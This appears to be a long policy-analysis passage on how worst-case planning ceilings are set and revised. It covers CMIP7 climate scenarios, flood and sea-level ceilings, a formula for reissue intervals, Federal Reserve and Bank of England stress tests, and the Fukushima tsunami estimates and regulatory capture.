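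Climate modellers around the world run a shared set of experiments roughly every seven years through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). A committee writes the emissions scenarios for each round. The highest scenario was RCP8.5, from 2011, until SSP5-8.5 succeeded it in 2017. Both assumed a huge expansion in fossil fuel use.

In April 2026 the committee replaced them. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) that such high emissions "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. Their new top scenario, High, assumes that governments abandon climate policies and that clean technology gets cheaper more slowly.

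Final figures followed in September. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that the world emits 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100 under the High scenario, compared with about 126 billion under SSP5-8.5. Total emissions from 2024 to 2100 are half as large. Warming by 2100, measured from the late nineteenth century, falls from about 4.7°C to 3.3°C in the same simple climate model. This was the first substantial fall, since the top scenarios of the three previous generations had all produced between 4.6 and 4.9°C.

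Warming above 4°C is still possible. The model's 5 to 95% range for High reaches 4.4°C in 2100, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. By 2150, High has about a 60% chance of passing 4°C. Even if governments only keep their present policies, the chance is about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. As in California, much of the revision was in the timing. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, from PBL, the Dutch environmental research institute where Van Vuuren works, notes that under High, warming reaches the old scenario's 2100 level in about 2150.

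Part of the fall was predictable, because a ceiling for a fixed date tends to come down as years pass without the worst happening. Suppose a town of 10,000 people could grow by at most 1,000 a year, so its ten-year ceiling is 20,000. If it has only 11,000 people after five years, the same maximum rate gives a ceiling of 16,000 for the same date. Global emissions followed a middle path for years, so even a rapid increase now would start from a lower level than the old scenario assumed.

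The same process raised the bottom of the range. Emissions did not fall after 2020 as the most optimistic scenario had required, and the committee now considers some overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable.

### The dispute over the old scenario

RCP8.5 came from around the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy then available, but many later studies presented it as "business as usual". In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame this on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenario and the climate scientists who used it.

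Treating RCP8.5 as a forecast makes the revision look like more progress than it was. Projected warming by 2100 is about 1.7°C lower under current policies than under RCP8.5. Hausfather and his co-authors estimate that policy and technology account for only about 0.7°C of that difference, because the world was probably never on course for RCP8.5. They acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened without those changes.

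Pielke (2026), a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, draws the harsher conclusion in *The Retreat Continues* that tens of thousands of studies need careful reconsideration. He is right that a study which used RCP8.5 as a forecast has probably overstated the damage by 2100. But one that used it to test whether a bridge could survive extreme heat may need little change, since the same heat could come later or if the climate is more sensitive than assumed.

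President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" It had not, because a worst case is not a projection. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the Trump administration supports the policy rollback that the new High scenario describes.

The committee may have made this misreading easier by refusing to attach likelihoods. It required only that each scenario be plausible, meaning its chance is not negligible, and acknowledged that this is a subjective judgement. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that the reluctance to give likelihoods had left RCP8.5 open to misunderstanding (Harvey 2026, *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*). A rough probability would also have helped users judge the new ceiling. According to Harvey, some researchers involved in the process had expected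 a slightly more extreme ceiling.

Lowering a ceiling can therefore damage its issuer's credibility even when good evidence supports the change. Critics had questioned the coal use assumed in RCP8.5 since at least 2017, but the scenario's successor stayed in the official set until 2026. The fixed CMIP cycle explains much of that delay. Fear of giving opponents a victory could lengthen delays elsewhere.

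### Should ceilings be allowed to fall?

The revisions so far do not support a general rule that evidence pushes ceilings up.

| Ceiling and date of revision | Direction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, eastern United States, 1978 | Up 10 to 30% | New estimates with the same basic equation |
| Rainfall, high Rocky Mountains, 1988 | Down 10 to more than 40% | New regional estimates |
| Rainfall, California, 1999 | Mixed, average 0 | New regional estimates |
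| Rainfall, several eastern states, by 2024 | Down 20 to 60% | New judgements about where storms can strike |
| Sea level, Thames and UK, by 2009 | Down, from 4.2 to 1.9 metres | Mostly not comparable, as the old figure included storm surge |
| Sea level, California, 2018 | Up to 3.1 metres | New mechanism for ice loss |
| Sea level, California, 2024 | Down to 2.0 metres | Revised ice model and a stricter test of plausibility |
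| UK influenza deaths, 2014 to 2019 | Up 9% | Update of an existing scenario |
| UK deaths from another new disease, 2014 to 2019 | No net change | Continued reliance on SARS |
| Nankai Trough deaths, 2012 | Up 13-fold | The 2011 disaster and a wider definition |
| Nankai Trough deaths, 2025 | Down 8% | Better protection, partly offset by new terrain data |
| Highest climate emissions for 2100, 2026 | Down 56% | Cheaper clean energy, climate policy and a lower starting point |

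Ceilings fell at least as often as they rose in these cases, which are well known rather than randomly sampled. The two most dramatic rises followed a disaster and the discovery of a new mechanism, and a smaller fall came later in both cases. Two examples are too few to rely on, but if the pattern held more widely, planners should discount part of any sudden rise.

Some planners might still prefer a rule that ceilings may only rise. Such a rule would protect users if scientists lowered their estimates by mistake, as they did with ozone, and would stop officials from cutting a ceiling to save money. It would also ensure that an owner who had built to a high ceiling didn't later see a rival allowed to build to a lower one.

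But the rule turns ordinary errors into a permanent upward bias. Suppose the worst possible flood is always 4 metres deep, and each review is equally likely to estimate it at 3.5 or 4.5 metres. A ceiling that can move both ways will be right on average, but one that can only rise has a 94% chance of reaching 4.5 metres within four reviews, and it will then stay there. Under the same rule, California would still be telling planners to consider 3.1 metres, and Japan could not lower its ceilings to account for new sea walls. Officials might also hesitate to raise a ceiling on early evidence if they could never lower it again.

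Ceilings should therefore move both ways, but when a ceiling is only used to test a plan, lowering it should require stronger evidence than raising it. One credible study could justify raising it provisionally. Lowering it should require either evidence against the mechanism on which it was based, preferably from a second research group, or protection that inspectors have checked. A run of quiet years would not be enough unless the ceiling has a fixed end date, in which case the time already passed limits what can still happen. Where owners must build to the ceiling, as with American dams, raising it should require evidence as strong as lowering it.

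## How long a ceiling should stand

An authority that is willing to lower its ceilings as well as raise them must still decide how often to review them. California chose five years for sea level, and Congress chose ten for rainfall. Either could be right, because the best interval depends on how fast the evidence changes and how much a reissue costs. Reissuing too often wastes money on reviews and forces users to keep changing their plans, while waiting too long leaves them relying on a figure that may become less accurate each year. Businesses face much the same problem when they decide how often to reorder stock, and the same simple mathematics applies.

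### Balancing two costs

Suppose the authority reissues the ceiling every T years, and each reissue costs K, including what users spend on revising their plans. Between reissues, the ceiling that the evidence would justify drifts away from the one in force at a rate g, and each unit of the resulting error costs users c a year.

Reissues then cost K/T a year on average. The error is zero on the day of publication and grows to gT just before the next reissue, so it averages gT/2 and costs cgT/2 a year. Adding the two gives:

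average yearly cost = K/T + cgT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when a slight delay would save exactly as much on reissues as it added in errors. That happens when K/T² = cg/2, which gives:

T = √(2K/(cg))

Suppose a sea-level ceiling costs £20 million to reissue, the justified figure moves by 0.02 metres a year, and each metre of error costs users £80 million a year. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative. The best interval between revisions is √(40/1.6) = √25, or 5 years.

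| Interval | Reissues, £ million a year | Errors, £ million a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| 2.5 years | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 years | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 years | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 years | 1 | 16 | 17 |

The total changes little near the best interval. It would be only 6% higher at seven years than at five, so an authority needn't spend long choosing between them. It doesn't need precise values for K, c and g either. If it overestimated the cost of a reissue by a factor of four, it would choose ten years instead of five, and the total would be 25% higher.

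If the drift were 25 times faster, at 0.5 metres a year, the best interval would be √(40/40), or 1 year. The interval falls only fivefold, from 5 years to 1, because it depends on the square root of the drift. With yearly reissues, the ceiling would be out by 0.5 metres just before each one, compared with 0.1 metres in the slower case. The total cost would be £40 million a year, compared with £104 million if the five-year cycle were kept.

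### When the evidence moves both ways

Steady drift in the justified ceiling should rarely force a competent authority to revise its published figures. If officials know that the ceiling will rise by 0.02 metres a year, they can publish a table of figures for future dates. Unpredictable movement is harder to handle, as when one study of ice cliffs raises the ceiling and the next lowers it.

Movements in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the typical error grows with the square root of time. Let σ, the volatility, be the standard deviation of the change over one year. After four years the typical error is about 2σ, rather than 4σ. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average error over the interval is about 0.53σ√T, and the yearly cost becomes:

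average yearly cost ≈ K/T + 0.53cσ√T

This is lowest when:

T ≈ 2.4 × (K/(cσ))^(2/3)

With the same K and c, and a volatility of 0.1 metres, the best interval is about four and a half years. If the evidence were eight times as volatile, the best interval would fall to a quarter of that, about 13 months. If a steady drift were eight times faster, its best interval would fall only to about a third. Unpredictable errors grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so the authority has to shorten the interval a lot to reduce them much.

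A fixed calendar also works badly for this kind of movement, because in some intervals the evidence ends up where it started and the authority carries out a full review that changes nothing. This strengthens the case for triggers, provided someone can tell from the evidence how far the justified ceiling has moved without a full review.

### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas include the cost of an error only until the authority corrects it. But if a port builds a quay to a faulty ceiling, the quay will still be too low after the reissue, perhaps for another 60 years. Each year of delay adds more structures with the same fault. Where building is irreversible, c should include these later costs, which can make the best interval much shorter.

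The formulas also treat an error of 0.2 metres as twice as bad as one of 0.1 metres, and a ceiling that is too low as no worse than one that is too high. But water that stops just below the top of a wall does little harm, while slightly more can flood a district. An average cost per metre is a poor guide to a loss that a town could not recover from.

Loss of trust is harder to include. Users who have revised their plans for three reissues in six years may ignore the fourth, which would favour a longer interval. But users also lose trust in a figure they know is out of date, so an authority can't protect its reputation just by leaving the ceiling alone.

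### The headroom condition

An interval with the lowest average cost can still leave people in danger. While a ceiling is in force, the world may be moving towards it, and users need time to respond after a new one comes out. The ceiling must therefore cover all the movement that could occur over the interval plus the lead time:

headroom ≥ fastest plausible movement per year × (interval + lead time)

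If the sea could rise by 20 mm a year, the authority reissues the ceiling every five years, and a new wall takes 20 years to build, the ceiling needs 25 years × 20 mm a year, or 0.5 metres, of headroom. This calculation uses the speed of the sea itself, which can differ greatly from the drift g because a new theory can suddenly raise the justified ceiling without any change in sea level.

With only 0.4 metres of headroom, no interval between reissues would be short enough, because the sea could rise by that much while the wall was being built. The authority would need to set a higher ceiling, or users would need to build faster. For defences that take decades to build, faster construction helps more than frequent reissues. Halving the construction time would reduce the headroom required by 0.2 metres, while reissuing every year instead of every five would reduce it by only 0.08 metres.

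The interval in this condition is the actual time between revisions, which can be longer than the scheduled time. California's H++ figure was due for replacement after five years but lasted more than six, so anyone who calculated the headroom from the official schedule would have allowed too little.

### Bank stress tests

Banking regulators reissue a worst case far more often than flood authorities do. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs a stress test that estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Federal Reserve uses the result to set each bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold.

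According to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), the 2026 scenario covered 32 banks. In it, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* notes that the Fed emphasised its scenarios are not forecasts. But because the results determine how much capital banks must hold, the scenario works more like the American rainfall ceiling than the English sea-level one. A harsher scenario can cost a bank money even if the bank itself has not changed.

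The Fed sets the scenario's severity partly by rule. Under its 2013 guide, unemployment in the scenario normally rises by 3 to 5 percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. It must therefore rise by 5.5 points from a starting rate of 4.5%, while 3 to 5 points is enough from 8%. This countercyclical design makes the imaginary recession deeper when the economy is doing well. Without it, banks could be required to hold the most capital during a real recession, and they might respond by cutting their lending.

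A rule like this also makes each reissue less work, because officials can update the scenario as the economy changes without reconsidering the method. In October 2025 the Fed proposed similar guides for more of the scenario's variables. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the proposal, the Fed wanted to make scenarios more predictable while keeping some freedom to adjust them to the economic cycle.

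### The American dispute over yearly swings

Results can change a lot in a year. In the 2024 test, the banks' capital as a share of their risk-weighted assets fell by 2.8 percentage points. In 2025 it fell by 1.8 points, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called the volatility "excessive".

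Banking groups sued the Fed soon after it announced in December 2024 that it would reform its stress tests. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that they wanted the public to be able to comment on the scenarios before the Fed used them. They also complained that secret models produced volatile and sometimes unfair results (Hintze, 2026).

The Fed first proposed to base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest results. For 2024 and 2025 the average fall would be 2.3 points, so the drop from 2.8 to 1.8 would reach the banks in two steps. Each year, the average changes by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If the results vary randomly around a constant level, averaging halves the typical yearly change.

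Averaging also delays the response to real changes in risk. If the banks became much riskier and the measured loss jumped from 2 points to 5, the average in the first year would be only 3.5. The other half of the increase would not reach the buffers until a year later. The delay works against banks when their results improve. According to *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks*, an analysis of the Dodd-Frank Act stress test (DFAST), 16 of the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026 would have faced a larger measured loss under averaging.

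The Fed's second proposal was to publish its models and consult on the scenarios every year. A supporter on its board argued that openness would increase confidence in the test's fairness and help the Fed improve the test (Federal Reserve, 2025). American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reported that critics feared banks could "game the result". A bank that knew the models were lenient on one kind of loan could buy more of those loans and reduce its measured loss without becoming safer.

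The interval formulas assume that drift comes from outside, so they miss the effect of people adapting to the ceiling. A bank can rearrange its business around a familiar scenario, whereas a dam owner cannot move the dam to wherever the rainfall estimate is lowest. The longer the scenario stays the same, the less it may reveal. Regulators therefore have a reason to vary it even when the economic evidence has not changed.

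Consultation also takes time, so a staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed starting each test from the banks' accounts on 30 September instead of 31 December. Kaohoon International's *Fed Proposes Major Overhaul of Bank Stress Tests for More Transparency* reports that the Fed had separately proposed that new buffers, which follow results in June, take effect in January instead of October. That would double the banks' lead time from about three months to six.

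Under the old dates, the accounts used to set a buffer were 21 months old when the next buffer replaced it. Under the proposed dates, they would be 27 months old, and with averaging, half of the result would come from accounts 39 months old. The test would still be annual, but together these changes would make the requirement respond to events much more slowly than a yearly cycle suggests.

### What the Fed decided in 2026

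In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) published the year's final scenarios, which were similar to the drafts it had released for comment in October. It also froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that in June the banks recorded their smallest loss of capital since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020, but their buffers stayed the same. The Fed had updated the scenario on time without changing how much capital any bank had to hold.

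The Fed's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are largely similar to the proposals, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report from TNOnline. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models. Averaging begins in 2028 so that it uses only results from models the public has commented on. The Fed expects the changes together to roughly halve yearly swings in capital requirements, with little effect on the total.

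Under the rules, banks with large trading businesses also face two different market shocks each year. For each bank, the Fed will count whichever shock causes the larger loss. This gives regulators some of the benefit of a scenario set while preventing banks from choosing the easier shock.

Governor Michael Barr voted against the rules. According to TNOnline, he believes they will significantly weaken the test and may leave regulators relying on one that lacks credibility. His concern about credibility is reasonable, because a bank that can study the models and comment on the scenario has more chances to lower its own requirement. The Fed can limit that risk by publishing its reasons for each change, but only future tests will show whether it resists pressure for milder scenarios. The banking groups were satisfied enough to drop their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed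 Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

### Britain's move to a two-year cycle

The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, used to run a full test of the largest banks every year, under a framework it set out in 2015. From 2025 it expects to run one every other year, using a "severe but plausible" recession scenario that is usually countercyclical. The yearly cycle had already slipped. The Bank's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) gives 2022/23 as the last full test under the old framework. In 2024 the Bank ran a smaller exercise using mainly its own estimates.

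The Bank's reasons fit the interval formula well. Full tests take a lot of work for banks, which raises K. Banks also hold much more capital than they did during the 2008 financial crisis, so a somewhat too mild scenario does less harm, which lowers c. For the best interval to double from one year to two, K/(cg) must be four times as large if the risks drift steadily, or K/(cσ) about 2.8 times as large if they move unpredictably. The Bank did not publish such a calculation, and it also wanted to support the competitiveness and growth of British banking, an aim unrelated to how fast the risks change.

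Under the headroom condition, the longer interval matters more for banks than for a coastal town. A bank can rebuild capital fairly quickly by holding back dividends, so its lead time is months rather than decades, and the interval makes up most of the period the ceiling has to cover. With a six-month lead time, testing every two years instead of every year extends that period from 18 months to 30.

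The Bank tries to compensate with less demanding checks in the years between full tests. Its staff can estimate the effects of a recession without asking banks for full submissions, or examine one part of the banks' business. Separate exploratory tests cover dangers outside the usual economic cycle, such as climate change. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes speech on approach to and developments in stress testing* (2025) summarises a January 2025 speech in which a Bank official described this approach as combining predictability with adaptability. Banks know when the next full test is due, and the Bank can still look for new problems in the meantime.

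During the Covid-19 pandemic the Bank also ran a reverse stress test, in which staff started with a given loss of capital and worked out how bad the economy would have to become to cause it. The test estimates headroom directly, and officials can repeat it without issuing a new scenario. Flood authorities could similarly estimate each year how much sea-level rise their existing defences can still withstand.

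The Bank of England's two-year cycle of full stress tests is now facing difficult conditions for the first time. In August 2026 the Bank still expected to run full tests every other year, according to its *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies*, so the next is due in 2027. But the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes continuing disruption to energy markets from conflict in the Middle East, growing concern about government debt and a greater chance of several problems striking at once. It also finds that the British financial system has so far been resilient. If a severe recession began before the next full test, banks would enter it with buffers informed by a 2025 scenario, and their safety would depend on the extra capital the Bank cited as a reason for testing them less often.

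## Which body should issue the ceiling

The Bank of England can change its own testing cycle because it writes the scenario, runs the test and supervises the banks that take it. Few other ceilings are controlled by a single body. A ceiling could come from the operator that pays for protection, the industry's regulator, central government, a scientific committee or a standing independent panel of experts whose job is to check such figures. A good issuer needs access to the evidence, independence from those who gain or lose by the result, the power to make users act on the ceiling, and accountability for its mistakes.

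Before the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, an operator, a regulator, a government council and two groups of experts had all considered the tsunami risk on Japan's Pacific coast. Their records show how each kind of issuer can fail.

### Fukushima's tsunami ceiling

Between 1966 and 1972, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained its licences for the station on the assumption that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) of the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which the Japanese cabinet set up, traces this figure to a single tsunami, which reached that height at Onahama, a port about 40 km south of the site, after an earthquake in Chile in 1960.

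In February 2002 a subcommittee of engineers and scientists at the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a better method in *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*. Analysts start with the largest past tsunamis at a site. They model the earthquake behind each one and check that the model reproduces the recorded wave heights. They then vary features of the fault, such as its depth and angle, run the simulation many times and keep the highest wave. The result must exceed every historical tsunami at the site, and the society found that it was on average twice as high as the historical tsunamis.

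TEPCO used the method to raise its ceiling to 5.7 metres, and used it again in 2009, with newer data on the seabed and tides, to raise the ceiling to 6.1 metres. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) lists the work that followed the 2002 estimate, including raising pumps and making buildings more watertight.

The method dealt carefully with recorded earthquakes but gave little help with places that had none on record. According to the press report *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*, the society's example models left a gap near the Japan Trench, far off the Fukushima coast, because no known tsunami had started there.

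Five months later, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, the government's official body for earthquake assessment, judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the trench from Sanriku, in the north, to Boso, near Tokyo. It also cautioned that scientists had probably missed some great earthquakes from the sixteenth century and earlier because so few records survive. The lack of a recorded great earthquake along part of the trench was therefore weak evidence that the area was safe.

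TEPCO did not calculate what this warning meant for Fukushima until the spring of 2008. Its staff moved a modelled earthquake from the sea off Sanriku, about 200 km to the north, to the sea off Fukushima. The modelled wave was more than 15 metres high. The company also tested a draft model of the Jogan tsunami of 869, by the seismologist Kenji Satake and colleagues, and got a wave of more than 9 metres.

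| Date | Basis of the figure | Height at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 to 1972 | Wave at Onahama in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Engineering society's method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Government warning of 2002, with the Sanriku model | More than 15 m |
| 2008 | Draft model of the Jogan tsunami | More than 9 m |
| 2009 | Engineering society's method, with newer data | 6.1 m |
| March 2011 | Actual flood around Units 1 to 4 | Mostly 11.5 to 15.5 m |

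The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the reference level for these heights. On 11 March 2011 the sea covered that ground to a depth of 1.5 to 5.5 metres and cut off almost all the station's emergency power. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors overheated, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Investigation Committee puts the tsunami at more than 15 metres. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* puts the wave at about 13 metres near the tide gauge and gives higher figures for the floodwater on land.

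The 2008 calculation came close to the actual flood partly by luck. The 2011 earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, released roughly 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2. The government's scientists had found a real danger but greatly underestimated the earthquake that could cause it.

### TEPCO's defence

TEPCO called its 15-metre result hypothetical. The engineering society's method included no earthquake near the trench off Fukushima, and there was no agreed model for one. The Jogan model was also unfinished. When TEPCO looked for sand and mud from that tsunami, it found them in the north of Fukushima Prefecture but not in the south. The company added that the 2011 earthquake matched neither scenario.

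The company's best argument, and a reasonable one, was that it shouldn't have to spend money on a danger that the government had left out of its own plans. In January 2006 the Central Disaster Management Council, which also produces the Nankai Trough estimates, published a report on earthquakes along the Japan Trench. The council planned for earthquakes that had happened repeatedly and did not adopt the 2002 warning for the sea off Fukushima. But a nuclear operator has reason to prepare for rarer events than a coastal town does. British nuclear sites, for example, have to meet a much stricter flood standard than ordinary housing.

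Uncertainty about the models is a weaker excuse, because even the Jogan figure was about 3 metres above the height TEPCO had prepared for. According to the parliamentary inquiry into the disaster, TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a wave higher than the society's estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores.

TEPCO could have made cheaper preparations for a 15-metre wave even if doubts about the wave justified delaying a huge sea wall. The company had no manuals for a total loss of power and no stock of equipment to restore it. Its workers had to operate valves with car batteries. If TEPCO had used 15 metres only to test its plans, as English developers use the 1.9-metre sea-level ceiling, it could have found these weaknesses without first settling how likely the wave was.

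### The parliamentary commission's verdict

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its own commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), it called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission concluded that NISA's lack of expertise had led to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In one case, NISA told operators they did not need to plan for a complete loss of mains and backup power, then asked them to write the justification.

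NISA also accepted the engineering society's method as a standard without examining whether it was valid. The commission found that the society had chosen the method through an unclear process, with improper involvement by power companies. The society's list of 51 people, including secretaries, omits their employers, so a reader cannot tell how many worked for the industry. The subcommittee did have expertise, since its members included Satake, whose later work on the Jogan tsunami gave TEPCO one of its warnings.

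The Investigation Committee described a simpler failure. In its view, the regulators were responsible for setting the method and criteria for tsunami safety, but it found no evidence that they had tried. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a second regulator, had spent five years revising its earthquake guide with no tsunami specialist on the subcommittee. NISA received results from TEPCO's test calculations in 2009 and again in March 2011, but did not ask for stronger defences either time.

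As a result, each body could wait for another. In June 2009 TEPCO asked the engineering society to decide which earthquake models to use. It had also put off its tsunami review until the final report of a safety check that NISA had ordered. That report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO privately moved the deadline to January 2016, and NISA did not follow up. Government scientists were slow too. *Change of giant tsunami study and the risk evaluation of the NPP* (Okamura, 2014) recalls that the Headquarters had almost finished evaluating the Jogan earthquake when the 2011 earthquake struck.

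TEPCO had other reasons to delay. According to the parliamentary commission, it feared that new rules would interrupt operations at its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. The Investigation Committee adds that people can take any safety improvement as an admission that the old arrangements were unsafe. An operator that issues its own ceiling faces this problem whenever it raises that ceiling. In a later list of lessons, *Table of measures taken arrangement proposed by Committee Ohmae*, TEPCO questioned whether an academic society's evaluation was enough and said it would no longer wait for the regulator to act.

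### The American recalculation

The United States gave operators less discretion. In March 2012 its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required the operator of every active nuclear plant to recalculate the plant's flood and earthquake hazards with current data and methods, and NRC staff reviewed the calculations. This used the operators' knowledge of their sites but gave them no choice about whether to examine the danger. Many operators reported at least one possible flood worse than the one their plant was designed for.

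The arrangement still depended on other bodies. For heavy rain, operators could start from the federal rainfall ceilings, many of which were decades old. A regulator can order a new calculation, but the result may be out of date if nobody has maintained the figures it uses.

The NRC then had to decide what operators should have to do about a higher hazard. It had already ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators for emergencies beyond their original design. Its staff drafted a rule that would have required operators to protect this equipment against the recalculated floods and earthquakes. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement.

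The majority relied on the rules that limit when the NRC can impose new requirements on existing plants. Unless a change is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC must normally show a substantial safety benefit that justifies the cost. The majority preferred to judge each plant separately. The dissenting commissioners objected that operators were now allowed to protect emergency equipment against only the old hazard, even where their own calculations showed a greater one.

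The majority was right that a higher estimate does not prove every plant needs the same work. One site may have spare height in its defences, while another may lose its pumps if the water rises by a few centimetres. But equipment meant for an extreme flood is of little use if the same flood can destroy it. A better rule would have required operators to protect the equipment to the new level unless they showed that their plant could cope without it.

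Even so, the NRC avoided the worst of NISA's failure. Operators had to produce the new figures, and the commissioners had to vote on what to do about them.

### Separating the hazard from the choice of protection

The American dispute raises the broader question of whether the people who estimate a danger should also decide how much protection to buy. In the town below the mountain lake, engineers can work out that a flood would be 4 metres deep at the bridge. The council might still build a 3-metre wall and spend the rest of the money on a hospital. That choice depends on what residents value, and engineers have no special authority to make it.

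The best reason to separate the two tasks is that anyone who must pay for a wall will be tempted to lower the estimate rather than admit that the wall is too short. If another body publishes the 4-metre figure, the council has to defend its 3-metre wall in public. In Japan, the 15-metre estimate never faced that kind of public scrutiny because NISA did not disclose its evaluations or instructions.

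Separation also lets scientists publish a high figure without forcing anyone to build to it. In 2012, a Japanese expert panel raised the estimated maximum height of a Nankai Trough tsunami from less than 20 metres to more than 34 metres (Claims Journal, 2012). Few towns could build a wall that high, but all of them could use the figure to plan evacuations. If the law had required walls to match, the panel would have faced heavy pressure to lower its estimate.

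Opponents of separation point out that deciding which extremes are plausible, as in California's 2.0-metre sea-level scenario, is never purely scientific. Scientists who make that judgement in private are choosing how much risk the public will bear while appearing only to report facts. The National Academies avoided this for rainfall by leaving the choice to public agencies.

A purely scientific estimate can also be hard to use. The 2002 warning gave the magnitude of a possible earthquake and a long stretch of sea where it could occur, but a power station's operator needs to know the wave height at its own site. Nobody had a duty to calculate that height, and almost six years passed before TEPCO did. Japan had separated the government scientists' assessment from the decision about protection, and the people responsible for protection were free to ignore the assessment.

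This objection is a strong reason to connect the two tasks, but it does not justify merging them. The public body that sets protection standards can choose the cut-off for implausible extremes and publish it. Scientists can then apply it without considering the cost of walls. When they publish a new estimate, the regulator should have to convert it into the figures users need and announce its decision by a fixed date.

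### How the five issuers compare

| Issuer | Access to evidence | Independence | Power to bind users | Accountability for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Best for its own site | Weak, because it pays for protection | Only over itself | Loses money, but neighbours bear much of the harm |
| Sector regulator | Good if it has its own experts and can demand data | Varies with its ties to industry and ministers | Strong | Parliament and the courts, if it keeps records |
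| Central government | Broad, but reliant on others for detail | Free of any one company, but exposed to budget pressure | Strong if it uses the law | Parliament and voters, though blame is easily spread |
| Scientific committee | Strong on research, weaker on individual sites | Usually good | None by itself | Mostly its members' reputations |
| Standing independent panel | Depends on its right to see data | Good if outsiders choose and fund it | None unless others must reply | Reputation and its published advice |

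An operator has the knowledge to set the ceiling but is a poor choice to issue it, because it also has a financial interest in the result. TEPCO produced the most useful estimate anyone made before the Fukushima disaster, then found reasons not to act on it. Operators should supply calculations and raise warnings, but another body should decide whether to change the ceiling in response.

A sector regulator can be the best or the worst choice. Its legal powers give its ceiling force, but if the industry captures the regulator, a low ceiling becomes the official one. The regulator also needs staff who can challenge an operator's model, as central banks have for their stress tests. NISA lacked both the expertise and the independence, and its approval made the society's method look better tested than it was.

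Central government is well suited to issuing ceilings for dangers that affect many industries at once, such as those in Britain's National Risk Register. But it usually has to rely on departments and experts for the details, and it can overlook a warning from its own scientists, as the Japanese council did.

Scientific committees are usually more independent, but they have little to lose when they are wrong. The climate modellers who retired the highest emissions scenario faced public criticism, but no regulator could penalise them for keeping it so long. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2016) acknowledged the criticism of its tsunami method and urged engineers to face their failure to estimate the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Its response was honest but came after the damage, and the society never had the power to order a sea wall.

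A standing panel is better at challenging a ceiling than issuing one. The Dutch Signal Group can warn the Delta Commissioner about faster sea-level rise, but it cannot change the country's flood strategy. Such a panel needs access to unpublished calculations, a budget the industry does not control and a right to a public answer. It should also publish who employs its members, which the engineering society's subcommittee does not do.

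### Which tasks need one owner

It is better for several bodies to share the research, because a second team may find a mechanism the first has missed. Operators can calculate the effects at their own sites if the regulator sets the method and checks the results. An outside panel can challenge both. Ministers or parliament, rather than the issuing body, can decide how much protection to require, provided they explain any gap between the ceiling and the standard they set.

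One body should be responsible for publishing the ceiling in force, deciding whether new evidence has met a trigger for revision, and either reissuing the ceiling or explaining why it will not. If these duties are split, users can choose the lower of two figures, as two American dam engineers in the same state may do, or treat the question as unsettled for years. The responsible body should normally be an independent regulator if the danger falls within one industry, but it should be a named office in central government if the danger crosses industries.

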